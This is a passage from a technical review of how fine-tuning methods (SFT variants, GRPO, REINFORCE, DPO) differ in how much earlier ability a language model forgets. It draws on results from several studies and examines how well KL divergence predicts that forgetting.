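| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

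REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little, except for Llama on IFEval. REINFORCE was run without a baseline and wrong responses earned a reward of 0, so the reward gave them no negative gradient. Chen and colleagues also removed GRPO's KL penalty, and the balance of gain and forgetting stayed similar except, again, for Llama on IFEval. So neither the KL penalty nor the contrast between responses explains most of the difference from SFT.

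Some of the lost points may reflect a change in how the model responds more than a loss of knowledge. The Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0 after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzles.

### How fresh the responses must be

Chen and colleagues then kept the supervised loss and changed only the source of its data. In "Self-SFT", the starting model wrote all the responses before training, and the researchers kept the correct ones. Training on these responses still caused severe forgetting. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on MMLU, scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, more than the 28.9-point drop from training on the 70B model's responses.

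In Iterative-SFT, the policy generated new responses at the start of each pass through the prompts. The researchers tested it on two Qwen models, training for IFEval and MMLU. It matched or beat ordinary SFT on the trained task, with little or no forgetting. If each round kept up to five responses per prompt, as Self-SFT did, a pass could last about 500 updates, so the responses did not have to come from the latest version of the policy.

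The failure of Self-SFT is hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*, because the starting model's own correct responses are samples from the distribution that is closest according to the proof. In the same Llama run, Self-SFT ended with a KL divergence of 39.3, against 4.1 for GRPO. Repeated training on a limited set of samples seems to have moved the policy far from the distribution they came from. Cutting the learning rate tenfold reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes.

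Saved data can work with a supervised loss. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on responses from a GRPO run, the model learned slightly less and forgot slightly more than it did with GRPO. Tang and colleagues found something similar with best-of-2, where shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as the run itself.

Training on a model's own text can also preserve its existing abilities while it learns new material from other sources. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents mixed with general chat responses. The model kept more of its chat ability when it had written those responses itself than when the larger Qwen3-32B had written them.

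### Results that do not fit

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting in their own runs, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. Within each task, GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but the SFT method with the larger divergence did not always forget more. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MMLU, Self-SFT had a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while ordinary SFT had a divergence of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9 points.

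Divergence is an even less reliable guide to forgetting when comparing different tasks. GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in the 1B Llama model without any forgetting, while SFT on IFEval produced a smaller divergence of 61.1 but 26.2 points of forgetting. The same divergence may mean different things on different prompts, so a developer could use it to compare runs on one task but not to set a general limit.

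On-policy sampling does not guarantee that a model will keep its old knowledge either. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Minimising reverse KL moved the new-task curve and left the old-knowledge curve almost intact, but it began to damage the latter when the new task lay far enough away. When a single curve had to represent everything, reverse KL forgot slightly more than forward KL, reducing overlap with the old knowledge by 0.70 compared with 0.64. The usual expectation that a mode-seeking objective such as reverse KL forgets more therefore holds for a policy too simple to represent both tasks separately.

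The loss seems to matter more in the multilingual experiments of Zhang and colleagues. When they used SFT to train aya-3B on its own highest-scoring responses, its average score fell in all seven languages, by 3.0 to 10.6 points. DPO on pairs of its own responses never lowered the average by more than 0.5 points. The model wrote the data in both cases, so the source of the data cannot explain the difference. But SFT used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO, and Chen and colleagues had found that SFT on a model's own responses causes much less forgetting at a lower rate. Running both losses at several learning rates and comparing them at equal gains would show how much of the difference comes from contrasting responses.
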